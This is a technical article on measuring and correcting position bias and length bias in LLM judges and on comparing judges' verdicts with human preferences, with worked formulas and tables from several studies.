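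Swapping cannot remove a bias that depends on which response is in the favoured slot. A judge might have no preference between two responses but favour the first slot by 1.5 when the more confident-sounding response is there and by 0.5 otherwise. If A sounds more confident, the scores are +1.5 and +0.5, and q is +0.5. A judge with a real preference for A could give the same two scores. The equations have two unknowns and two observations, so they fit any pair of scores perfectly, and the fit can't be used to detect the error.

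Random variation also contributes to q and b. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. The protocol randomised the order between runs, so position may explain some of these changes. At temperature 0, which should remove random sampling, the two judges' averages were still 2.8 and 7.9 percent. A b of +1.5 from one pair may be partly noise, so you need an average over many pairs to learn much about the judge.

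### When the two orders contradict each other

One common rule is to declare a tie whenever the two orders favour different responses. The alternative is to average the two orders and use q. With scores of +2 and +1, the tie rule gives 0 and averaging gives +0.5. The rules differ only if the judge supplies magnitudes. A judge that answers just "A" or "B" gives +1 in both orders when it contradicts itself, so both rules give 0.

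Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned before choosing A, B or a tie. In one, they took the most probable verdict in each order and combined the two, so opposite verdicts cancelled out. In the other, they averaged the probabilities from both orders and then took the most probable verdict. They also tried each approach with the mean in place of the most probable verdict.

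| Verdict | When the orders were combined | RewardBench, correct | RewardBench, squared error | MT-Bench, correct | MT-Bench, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | After reading the verdicts | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Most probable | Before reading a verdict | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Mean | After reading the verdicts | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
| Mean | Before reading a verdict | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

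Averaging the two orders before taking the most probable verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench by more than 16 points. When position bias made the judge's two verdicts conflict, the judge tended to be more confident in the order in which it chose the better response, and the tie rule discards that difference in confidence.

Squared error nevertheless got worse, because a wrong verdict adds more to it than a tie does. On a scale from 0 to 1, with one correct winner, a tie is off by 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. A firm verdict has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so it beats a tie on average only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct, so a firm verdict improves it on average if it is right more than half the time. Breaking ties with verdicts that are right 65 percent of the time, for example, would improve accuracy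 and worsen squared error.

The mean avoids most of this trade-off. It was about as accurate as the better version of the most probable verdict, and its squared error was lower on both datasets because a contradictory pair got a score near the middle instead of a full vote for one side. If you have magnitudes, it therefore makes sense to store q itself and reduce it to a winner only when you need one. The tie rule is better suited to cases where a wrong verdict would do much more harm than a missing one.

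The tie rule also affects how win rates compare across judges. When Gondara and colleagues evaluated their trained models, they counted a response as half a win if the two orders disagreed. Under this rule, a judge whose verdicts often change with the order pulls every win rate toward 50 percent, so they compared win rates only within each judge.

### How large the bias is

Gondara and colleagues estimated position bias for each of their three judges by running 500 comparisons with the fixed response in both orders, scored on the scale from −2 to +2.

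| Judge | Average slot bias b | 95% interval | Correlation of q with the GPT-4 quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.33 | −0.42 to −0.24 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.33 | −0.42 to −0.24 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +0.89 | +0.79 to +0.99 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek and Qwen favored the second slot by a third of a step, while Nemotron favored the first by almost a full step. The last column compares each corrected preference with the difference between the two responses' GPT-4 ratings. Nemotron's corrected preferences barely followed that difference, so removing its bias left little useful information.

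The researchers also gave each judge 4,000 pairs of identical responses, so any preference had to come from position or noise. Nemotron called a tie only 42.3 percent of the time, and its average score was +0.92, close to the +0.89 from real pairs. DeepSeek and Qwen almost always called a tie, perhaps because they recognised that the texts were identical, yet both showed a clear bias on real pairs. Failing this test is therefore good evidence of position bias, but a judge can pass it and still be biased.

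In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested a much larger set of judges, 21 models from nine providers, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first slot, over runs in both orders. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. The table shows some of the judges for which they also measured how many verdicts changed after a swap.

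| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

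A judge with a small average position bias can still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. Minimax M2.7 had an average bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1 percent of the pairs. Some of those changes were probably random, and others may have favoured opposite slots and cancelled out in the average.

The position-bias column probably reflects more than a preference for one slot. If there are no ties, a judge that changes its verdict on 12.2 percent of pairs can move the first slot's share by at most 6.1 points, because each of those pairs gives one slot two wins instead of one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure is twice that limit. The most likely explanation is ties, which lower the first slot's share even for an unbiased judge. If such a judge calls 10 percent of pairs a tie and splits the rest evenly, it picks the first slot 45 percent of the time and scores 0.05. The measure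 also has no sign, so it doesn't show which slot a judge favours. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

These rates are mostly well below the 25 to 50 percent in the earlier studies, though the pairs and prompts differ. The newest judges date from March 2026, and Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures don't describe current models with reasoning on. Among the older models Wang and colleagues tested, reasoning before the verdict made severe position bias more common.

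### Why a repeatable verdict can still follow the slot

Rerunning the same prompt tests whether the judge returns the same verdict, a property that Norman and colleagues call test–retest reliability. It doesn't test for position bias, because the responses stay in the same slots. If v1 = q + b on one run, it is q + b on the next too. A judge that always picked the first slot would return the same verdict every time without comparing the responses.

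Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this in Norman and colleagues' data. On MT-Bench, its verdicts were the most repeatable of the 17 judges whose reliability they tested, with a score of 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it also had the largest position bias. Swapping the responses changed 18.9 percent of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-largest position bias. GPT-5.4-mini had a much lower reliability, 0.889, but swapping changed fewer of its verdicts than of Qwen's.

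Averaging repeated runs in one order reduces noise but not position bias. Fifty runs in the original order give a precise estimate of q + b, the quality difference plus the bias. If you can do only two runs per pair, it is better to do one in each order.

### Why an estimate from one task may not apply to another

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks fairly balanced in Norman and colleagues' results on MT-Bench, but Zhang and colleagues found that it strongly favored the second slot when comparing summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Swapping the order changed Haiku's choice in 908 of the 1,000 pairs they sampled. Of those 908 pairs, it picked the second slot both times in 794 and the first slot both times in one.

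Zhang and colleagues express the bias as a coefficient β, which is half of the slot's effect on the log-odds, and estimate it at about −2.35 for Haiku. Leaving ties aside, Haiku would then choose the summary in the second slot 99 percent of the time when two summaries are equally good. Norman and colleagues' 0.041 is on a different scale, but the shares of changed verdicts can be roughly compared. They are 12 percent on MT-Bench and about 91 percent on SummEval.

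The task is only one possible reason for the gap. Zhang and colleagues required the judge to answer with a single letter, and the wording of the two prompts probably differed in other ways. Many of the summaries may also have been close in quality, in which case even a moderate bias would decide the verdict. Cai and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks and found Haiku to be one of five that were order-sensitive, so results can differ between studies even on similar material.

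Position bias also varies between tests for other judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly favoured the second slot in Gondara and colleagues' test, but its estimated bias on SummEval was small enough that the true value could be zero. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot on SummEval and seemed to favour the first in Yagubyan's experiment. Yagubyan warns that GPT-4o-mini may instead have been favouring its own responses, because it wrote all the ones labelled A.

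An estimate of b therefore applies to a particular judge, prompt and kind of material. Subtracting a published MT-Bench figure from Haiku's verdicts on summaries would have removed almost none of Haiku's position bias.

### Balancing the slots instead of swapping every pair

Swapping every pair doubles the number of runs. If you need only an average, such as how far a new version of a model beats the old one, you can run each pair once, with the new version in the first slot for a random half of the prompts and in the second slot for the other half. Once the scores are converted so that positive favours the new version, half contain q + b and half contain q − b, so a constant bias b cancels in the average. Splitting the prompts exactly in half is better than tossing a coin for each one, because an uneven split leaves some of the bias in the average. With a bias of 0.89, a split of 110 to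 90 would leave an error of about 0.09.

Each score still contains the full bias, so balancing can't replace swapping when you act on single verdicts. But balancing leaves money for more prompts, which usually improves an average more than judging the same ones twice.

Without balancing, the order of the responses can decide which one wins. In their tournament, Gondara and colleagues ran each pair in only one order, with the response that came earlier in the list in the first slot. The list order was almost unrelated to quality. Without position bias, each of the four places in the list should win about 25 percent of the time, but Nemotron chose the first response in the list for 67.5 percent of these prompts. DeepSeek, which favours the second slot, chose the last one for 44.6 percent.

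Sometimes b can be estimated even though no pair appears in both orders. Cai and colleagues do this for comparisons among several models by giving every model a strength and every judge its own slot bias. Suppose a judge compares models X, Y and Z, with X in the first slot against Y, Y in the first slot against Z, and Z in the first slot against X. The log-odds in favour of the first slot are

X against Y: (strength of X − strength of Y) + b = 1.5

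Y against Z: (strength of Y − strength of Z) + b = 0.9

Z against X: (strength of Z − strength of X) + b = 0.3.

Adding the three lines cancels the strengths and leaves 3b = 2.7, so b is 0.9. X is then ahead of Y by 0.6, and Y and Z are equal.

This fails if, for example, X is in the first slot in every comparison and the other models are never compared with each other. The judge's preference for that slot then can't be distinguished from extra strength in X. A test of one new model against one old model has this problem unless some pairs appear in the opposite order.

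Cai and colleagues tested the method on human preference data using their five order-sensitive judges, with only 5 percent of the comparisons in the opposite order. A method that ignored the order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while estimates with a separate bias for each judge stayed stable. The method with separate biases assumes that each judge's bias is constant across comparisons, and it corrects the strengths of the models but not the verdicts on individual pairs.

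### A procedure

1. Give the judge about 100 pairs in which both responses are the same text, taken from your own task. If it often names a winner and usually picks the same slot, change the prompt or the judge before you continue.

2. Run a sample of real pairs in both orders, using the final prompt. Gondara and colleagues' 500 pairs gave an interval of about ±0.09 on a five-step scale, so 100 pairs should give about ±0.2. Include close pairs, because lopsided ones can hide the bias at the ends of the scale.

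3. Run part of the sample again without swapping. If about as many verdicts change as after a swap, most of the changes are noise. If far more change after a swap, position is the main cause.

4. For the full collection, swap every pair if you will use individual verdicts. If you need only averages, balance the slots exactly, and spread each model across both slots.

5. Report the average b with its sign, its interval and the scale, along with the share of pairs on which the orders contradicted each other and the rule you applied to them. If you use the first slot's win share instead of b, leave out the ties before you calculate it.

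6. Keep both raw scores for every swapped pair, so that others can recalculate q and b or apply a different rule.

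## Checking whether length drives the verdict

Swapping the order of the two responses cancels out a judge's preference for a slot, but not a preference for length. The longer response is longer in both orders, so a judge biased towards long answers favours it both times and its verdicts look consistent.

In the swap formula, let d be how much longer A is than B, and let c be how much the judge's score rises for each unit of extra length. Half the difference between the two raw scores is then q + c × d instead of the preference q alone. Swapping removes the slot bias but not the length effect, and more swaps will not separate that effect from q.

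### When a longer response deserves to win

Suppose someone pads the yeast answer by opening with "Great question! Bread has fascinated people for thousands of years" and closing by repeating the explanation. A judge that scores the answer higher because of this padding has made an error.

Suppose we instead add that the oven's heat expands the gas and then sets the dough. The answer is now longer only because it is more complete, and a good judge should prefer it.

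A longer answer can also include a second example or a more gradual explanation of how gluten forms. A curious reader may enjoy the extra detail more than a busy cook, who may skip it, so whether the judge should reward it depends on whose preferences the judge is supposed to predict.

Of the three additions, only padding is clearly an error, but all three can move the signed score by the same amount. The two tests below differ in how well they distinguish the additions.

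### Regressing the score on the length difference

The cheaper test needs only the scores you already have. Average each pair over both orders, measure the length difference in standard deviations, and fit a straight line:

signed score = a + c × (length of A − length of B) + remainder.

If A is always the new version of a system, a is its average advantage at equal length. If the labels A and B are assigned at random, a should be near zero. The slope c is how much the score rises when A is longer by one standard deviation. With 400 pairs and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of c is about 0.05.

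Say the judge gives a pair +0.6, A is longer by two standard deviations, and c is 0.4. The length effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the adjusted score is

0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

The correction changes the verdict from A to B, but it treats the whole slope as error, which assumes that length has no value of its own. If half of the slope reflects content or detail that readers want, only 0.4 should be subtracted, and A still wins with +0.2. In this example, B wins only if less than a quarter of the slope reflects what readers want.

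The regression can't show how large the legitimate part is. Adding other measurements, such as whether each response is correct, removes some of the effect of completeness from c. Formatting is worth adding too, because longer responses often contain more headings and lists.

There is some evidence that removing a length effect helps when the labels are based on correctness. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) applied such corrections to 33 reward models, which score one response at a time, and tested them on RewardBench. The best-performing correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about a point at most.

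### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The usual model for such corrections dates from April 2024. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, started from a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The correction works like this:

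1. For each instruction, subtract the length of the baseline's response from the model's and divide by the standard deviation of these differences. Pass the result through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and +1, so that the step from two to three standard deviations adds almost nothing.

2. Estimate how difficult each instruction is for the baseline, using all the models on the leaderboard together.

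3. For each model separately, fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's strength, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction.

4. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results.

Leaving difficulty aside, the regression has the form

probability that the model wins = σ(strength + φ × tanh(d)),

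where φ is the model's length coefficient. Take a strength of −0.4, a φ of 0.6 and a response that is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is about +0.06 and the predicted probability is 51 percent. Without the length term it is 40 percent.

Correcting for length changed the leaderboard. An older GPT-4 model's win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent, while that of a fine-tuned Mistral model whose responses were more than twice as long fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent, just below it. The correction also made win rates harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, and its length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses,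 rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this gain is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

A developer can exploit this kind of regression by cutting every response to a few characters, except for the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The short responses lose and the rest win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This manipulation raised GPT-4's score from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the original. Length-controlled win rates can also shift without manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when it was asked for responses of different lengths.

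The method corrects averages by estimating how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues list this as a simplifying assumption. It suits a leaderboard designed to stop developers from gaining places with longer text, but it suits a product team less well if users will read the responses at their actual lengths.

### WildBench's rule for slight wins

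*WildBench*, a benchmark of tasks from real users released in June 2024, uses a much simpler correction. Its judge chooses among five verdicts, from much better to much worse. If the judge rates a response only slightly better, and that response is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters, the verdict becomes a tie. Clear wins and slight wins by the shorter response remain unchanged.

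With a limit of 500 characters, a +1 for a response that is 800 characters longer becomes 0, and a +2 for the same response stays +2. The rule needs no regression, so it works on a single verdict, and it can't reverse a sign. If +0.6 counts as a slight win in the worked example above, the rule gives a tie where the regression gave −0.2.

Under this cautious rule, a complete answer that deserves a slight win does not get it, and a shorter response that should have won gets only a tie. One extra character can also change the verdict. The rule makes most sense when the judge's length bias is smaller than one step of the scale, which a regression on the same data can check.

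### Lengthening a response without adding content

An editing test comes closer to isolating the effect of padding. The judge compares a response with a longer version that adds no information. A judge without length bias should call a tie or prefer the original. The test should also include a control in which the longer response is more complete, because otherwise a judge that always returns a tie would pass.

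*Judging the Judges*, Soumik's April 2026 study of bias mitigation, tests judges on both expanded and shortened answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add no facts. For the control, Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40 percent of their length. The bias score is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

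| Judge | Basic prompt | Reasoning step by step | Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | Chose the complete answer in the control, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

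With the basic prompt, Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer text, while Claude leaned towards the shorter. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means the shorter text won six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. Its preference also disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning. The longer text won 22 more times than the shorter with Llama and 20 more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these differences are much harder to explain by chance.

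In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and counted a vote for the original as a vote for length, so about a third of the pairs don't test padding. One model wrote all the filler, so a judge may also have been reacting to that model's style.

Cruder padding can make a response less likely to win. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare a normal response with one repeated three times, and the repeated one lost more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost, while asking the responding model for a comprehensive answer raised its win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mostly by adding information.

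More length didn't always help, though. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21 percent of the time, those of about 708 words won 71 percent, and those of about 913 words won 67 percent. A straight line can't fit a peak like this, and neither can tanh, which levels off but never turns down. You can check whether your data have such a peak by plotting the average score against the length difference before fitting anything.

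If you run an editing test yourself, a person should check that the added text contains nothing new, and the test should use more than one kind of padding. The judge should compare every pair in both orders. The longer text was in the first slot in 34 of Soumik's 50 pairs, which lets some position bias into the score. You can also compare each version with a third response. The difference between the two signed scores then shows how much padding affects the score in a realistic comparison, where the judge doesn't see two versions of the same text side by side.

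### Can natural and edited pairs both be right?

Norman and colleagues reached a very different result in 2026. Among their 21 judges, the largest correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench's natural pairs was 0.0103. They conclude that validation no longer needs to prioritize length bias under standard pairwise prompts, but warn that other prompts and tasks may differ. Their 21 judges include all five of Soumik's.

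| Judge | Correlation with length, natural pairs | Preference for the longer text, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Such results can coexist in principle, because a length effect can be large in an editing test and small in ordinary use. Suppose quality gaps between natural responses have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge adds 0.1 for each standard deviation of extra length. If two edited versions have the same quality, length decides every verdict. On natural pairs, the quality gap usually decides, and if it is unrelated to length, the correlation between length and verdict is about 0.08.

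But 0.08 is still far above the published figures. Llama's 0.0011 would require an extra standard deviation of length to count for about 0.0014, which is negligible next to the quality gaps.

The figures are even stranger if better answers tend to be longer. Llama agreed with people on 84 percent of the MT-Bench pairs that people hadn't called ties. If its mistakes are unrelated to length, the correlation between its verdicts and length should be about 68 percent as large as the correlation for people's votes (2 × 0.84 − 1). A human correlation of 0.2, for instance, would imply about 0.14 for Llama. A correlation near zero means either that people's votes on these pairs were also unrelated to length, or that every judge's mistakes favoured shorter answers by just enough to cancel the relationship, which is hard to believe of 21 judges.

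Natural pairs from another dataset show a larger effect for the same model. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare answers to scientific questions from SciArena, a collection of researchers' votes. With citations, the amount of unique content and the models that wrote the answers held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer was 10.1 percentage points more likely to win when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. The material differs from MT-Bench, but 0.2 is far larger than 0.001.

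One possible explanation is how the two orders were combined. Suppose A is 100 words longer and the judge prefers it in both orders. The first slot wins in the original order and the second wins after the swap. If the calculation records the winning slot but keeps the length difference at +100 both times, the two verdicts cancel. Every pair with a stable verdict then contributes nothing, and the correlation is close to zero however strongly the judge favors longer responses. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation over runs in both orders, but their definition doesn't specify whether the lengths were swapped along with the responses. They plan to release the individual verdicts, which would settle the question.

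Even without such a problem, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.02 with 2,391 pairs, so the differences among the 21 judges mean little. Until someone has checked the calculation, the low figures are a weak reason to skip a length test. Soumik's results have their own flaws, but like those of Hou and colleagues, they indicate that Llama rewards length.

### How much length people want

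People's own preferences determine how much of a length effect to remove. Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the answers GPT-4 gave under three instructions with the AlpacaEval baseline. They also had people compare the same answers with baseline answers of similar length. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Instruction to the model | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
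|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, and the length-controlled figure overstated those answers' win rate by 24 points. Hu and colleagues take this as a fault in length control. The comparison isn't quite fair, because length control estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, while these people saw them at their actual lengths. The last column is a better benchmark, and against it the errors fall to between 2 and 10 points. Length control estimated equal-length preferences reasonably well, but the uncorrected judge was much closer to what people thought of the answers as written.

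Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared GPT-5.1's choices with the preferences of Reddit users on academic advice. GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments, while the users tended to favour concise, informal ones.

Hou and colleagues found both patterns with the same judges. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rises when the answer is one standard deviation longer.

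| Rater | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |

On SciArena, these judges showed a clear preference for longer answers and people did not. On ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, people favoured longer answers about twice as strongly as the judges. That result comes from 169 comparisons between the same two models, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for the model that wrote longer answers. A fourth judge, Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to compare responses, showed no significant length effect on either set.

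This suggests a better correction than subtracting the whole slope. Fit the same regression to human verdicts on the same pairs, on the same scale, and call its slope h. Then remove only the part that people don't share:

adjusted score = signed score − (c − h) × length difference.

In the worked example, an h of 0.2 gives 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.2. If h is larger than c, as it would be on ResearchQA, the correction raises the longer response's score. Removing the full length effect on that dataset would have moved the judges' verdicts further from people's preferences.

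Telling the judge to ignore length does not replace checking for its effect. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt, their four judges gave the same verdict as before in 97 to 99 percent of cases.

Estimating h takes many human labels from your own task. The ResearchQA estimate has a 95 percent interval from +13.9 to +29.0 points, so a couple of hundred comparisons can reveal a strong preference for length but could easily miss a five-point effect.

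## Comparing the judge's verdicts with human preferences

You need human labels to tell how much of a judge's length effect people share. You can use the same labels to measure how well the judge's verdicts match people's preferences in general. The comparison has five steps.

1. Choose whose preferences count. The raters should resemble the people who will read the responses. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's contractors used software engineers for the code and people with relevant degrees for the science questions.

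2. Collect several labels per pair from people who work independently and haven't seen the judge's verdict. With one label per pair you can calculate agreement, but you can't tell how often people disagree with each other.

3. Fix the treatment of ties before looking at any results. Decide whether people may answer "tie" and how small a signed score must be to count as one. A score averaged over both orders is rarely exactly zero, so without a threshold the judge will almost never call a tie.

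4. Compare the signs, using scores from both orders.

5. Compare the magnitudes separately, both with the strength of people's preferences and with how divided people are.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference builds a graded label

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people compare each pair. Annotators rated one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives a label of 1, 2 or 3 in either direction. The scale had no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset built the same way and explains that a forced choice makes annotators look harder for small differences.

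The team first removes pairs with no valid response. For each remaining pair, it keeps the three labels closest to each other, drops the pair if those three span more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. The table applies these rules to invented labels, with positive numbers favouring A.

| Annotators' labels | Three closest | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1 | +2, +2, +1 | +2 |
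| +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, −1 | 0 |
| +2, +1, −1 | +2, +1, −1 | none, pair dropped |
| +3, +3, −3, −3 | +3, +3, −3 | none, pair dropped |
| +3, +3, +3, −3, −3 | +3, +3, +3 | +3 |

In the last row, two of the five annotators strongly prefer B, but the final label is the same as if all five had strongly preferred A. If four annotators split evenly, the pair is dropped.

The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference are also misleading. The team dropped 10 percent of tasks because their labels were too far apart. The scale has no zero, so labels with opposite signs could survive this filter together only if they were +1 and −1. The 22 percent of samples that averaged to zero therefore all come from people who disagreed about which response was slightly better, rather than people who agreed that the two were equally good.

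Testing a judge on the final labels includes fewer pairs on which people disagree than the judge would be given in ordinary use. To know how the judge behaves on those pairs, you need each person's individual labels.

### Agreement, ties and kappa

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose one person and a judge each label 100 pairs.

| | Judge: A | Judge: tie | Judge: B | Total |
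|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 34 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 9 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Person: B | 5 | 1 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 48 | 4 | 48 | 100 |

With ties counted, the judge and the person agree on 34 + 2 + 34 = 70 pairs, or 70 percent. If you leave out the 20 pairs that the person called ties, they agree on 68 of 80, or 85 percent. If you leave out every pair that either of them called a tie, they agree on 68 of 78, or 87 percent. All three figures describe the same verdicts, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret unless you know which pairs it covers.

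Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.392. Kappa with ties counted is (0.70 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

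The best-known agreement figures come from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare responses to MT-Bench questions. They counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when the order of the responses was swapped. These are the results for the first turn of each conversation.

| Raters | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
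| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and this finding did a lot to make language model judges credible. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because current judges are much stronger.

The same study shows that leaving out ties can make a judge look better. On votes from Chatbot Arena, an early version of Claude agreed with people 84 percent of the time when ties were left out, close to GPT-4's 87 percent. But Claude's figure covered only 1,475 of 3,062 votes, while GPT-4's covered 1,944 of 3,066. With ties counted, agreement was 53 percent for Claude and 64 percent for GPT-4.

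### Why 85 percent agreement can mean a kappa of 0.51

In Norman and colleagues' test of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, with agreement of 84.9 percent. These two numbers seem inconsistent. If A and B were the only labels and equally common, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

Norman and colleagues attribute the low kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie) in a balanced mix. But that is less than the one half expected from two balanced labels, so the correction should be smaller, and kappa would be 0.77. Unequal label frequencies could lower kappa, but chance agreement would have to be 0.69 to explain the reported value. With two labels, both raters would have to favor the same label, each choosing it about 81 percent of the time,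 which doesn't fit a balanced mix.

Ties are a better explanation. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The invented table above treats ties the same way and gives almost the same numbers, 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If this is right, Gemini agreed with people on about 67 to 70 percent of all pairs, depending on how common ties were. Norman and colleagues don't report that figure, but it is close to the 66 percent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4.

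RewardBench's labels contain no ties, so it can serve as a check. Gemini's agreement there was 95.6 percent, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if the two labels were equally common. The reported kappa is 0.898.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure, and it is useful here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had slightly higher agreement than Gemini on MT-Bench, at 85.1 percent, but a kappa of only 0.484, probably because it did worse on the pairs people called ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. Publishing the full table of verdicts would still be clearer, because readers could calculate any of these measures from it.

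### How human disagreement limits agreement

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A and 30 percent prefer B. A judge that chooses A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, which is the highest rate possible. Two randomly chosen people will agree with each other only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by choosing what the majority prefers.

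The limit is higher when the judge is compared with a majority vote, because individual differences partly cancel out. The table shows how often a judge that always sides with the larger group would match different kinds of label.

| Share of people who prefer A | Two people agree | Judge matches one person | Judge matches a majority of three | Judge matches a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
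| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

In a real dataset the share varies from pair to pair. If two people agree with probability h on average and there are no ties, the limit on agreement with one person's label lies between h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2. The limit is lowest when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when the share is the same for every pair. With the 81 percent from Zheng and colleagues' study, the limit is between 81 and 89 percent, so GPT-4's 85 percent may have been the best possible result or several points below it.

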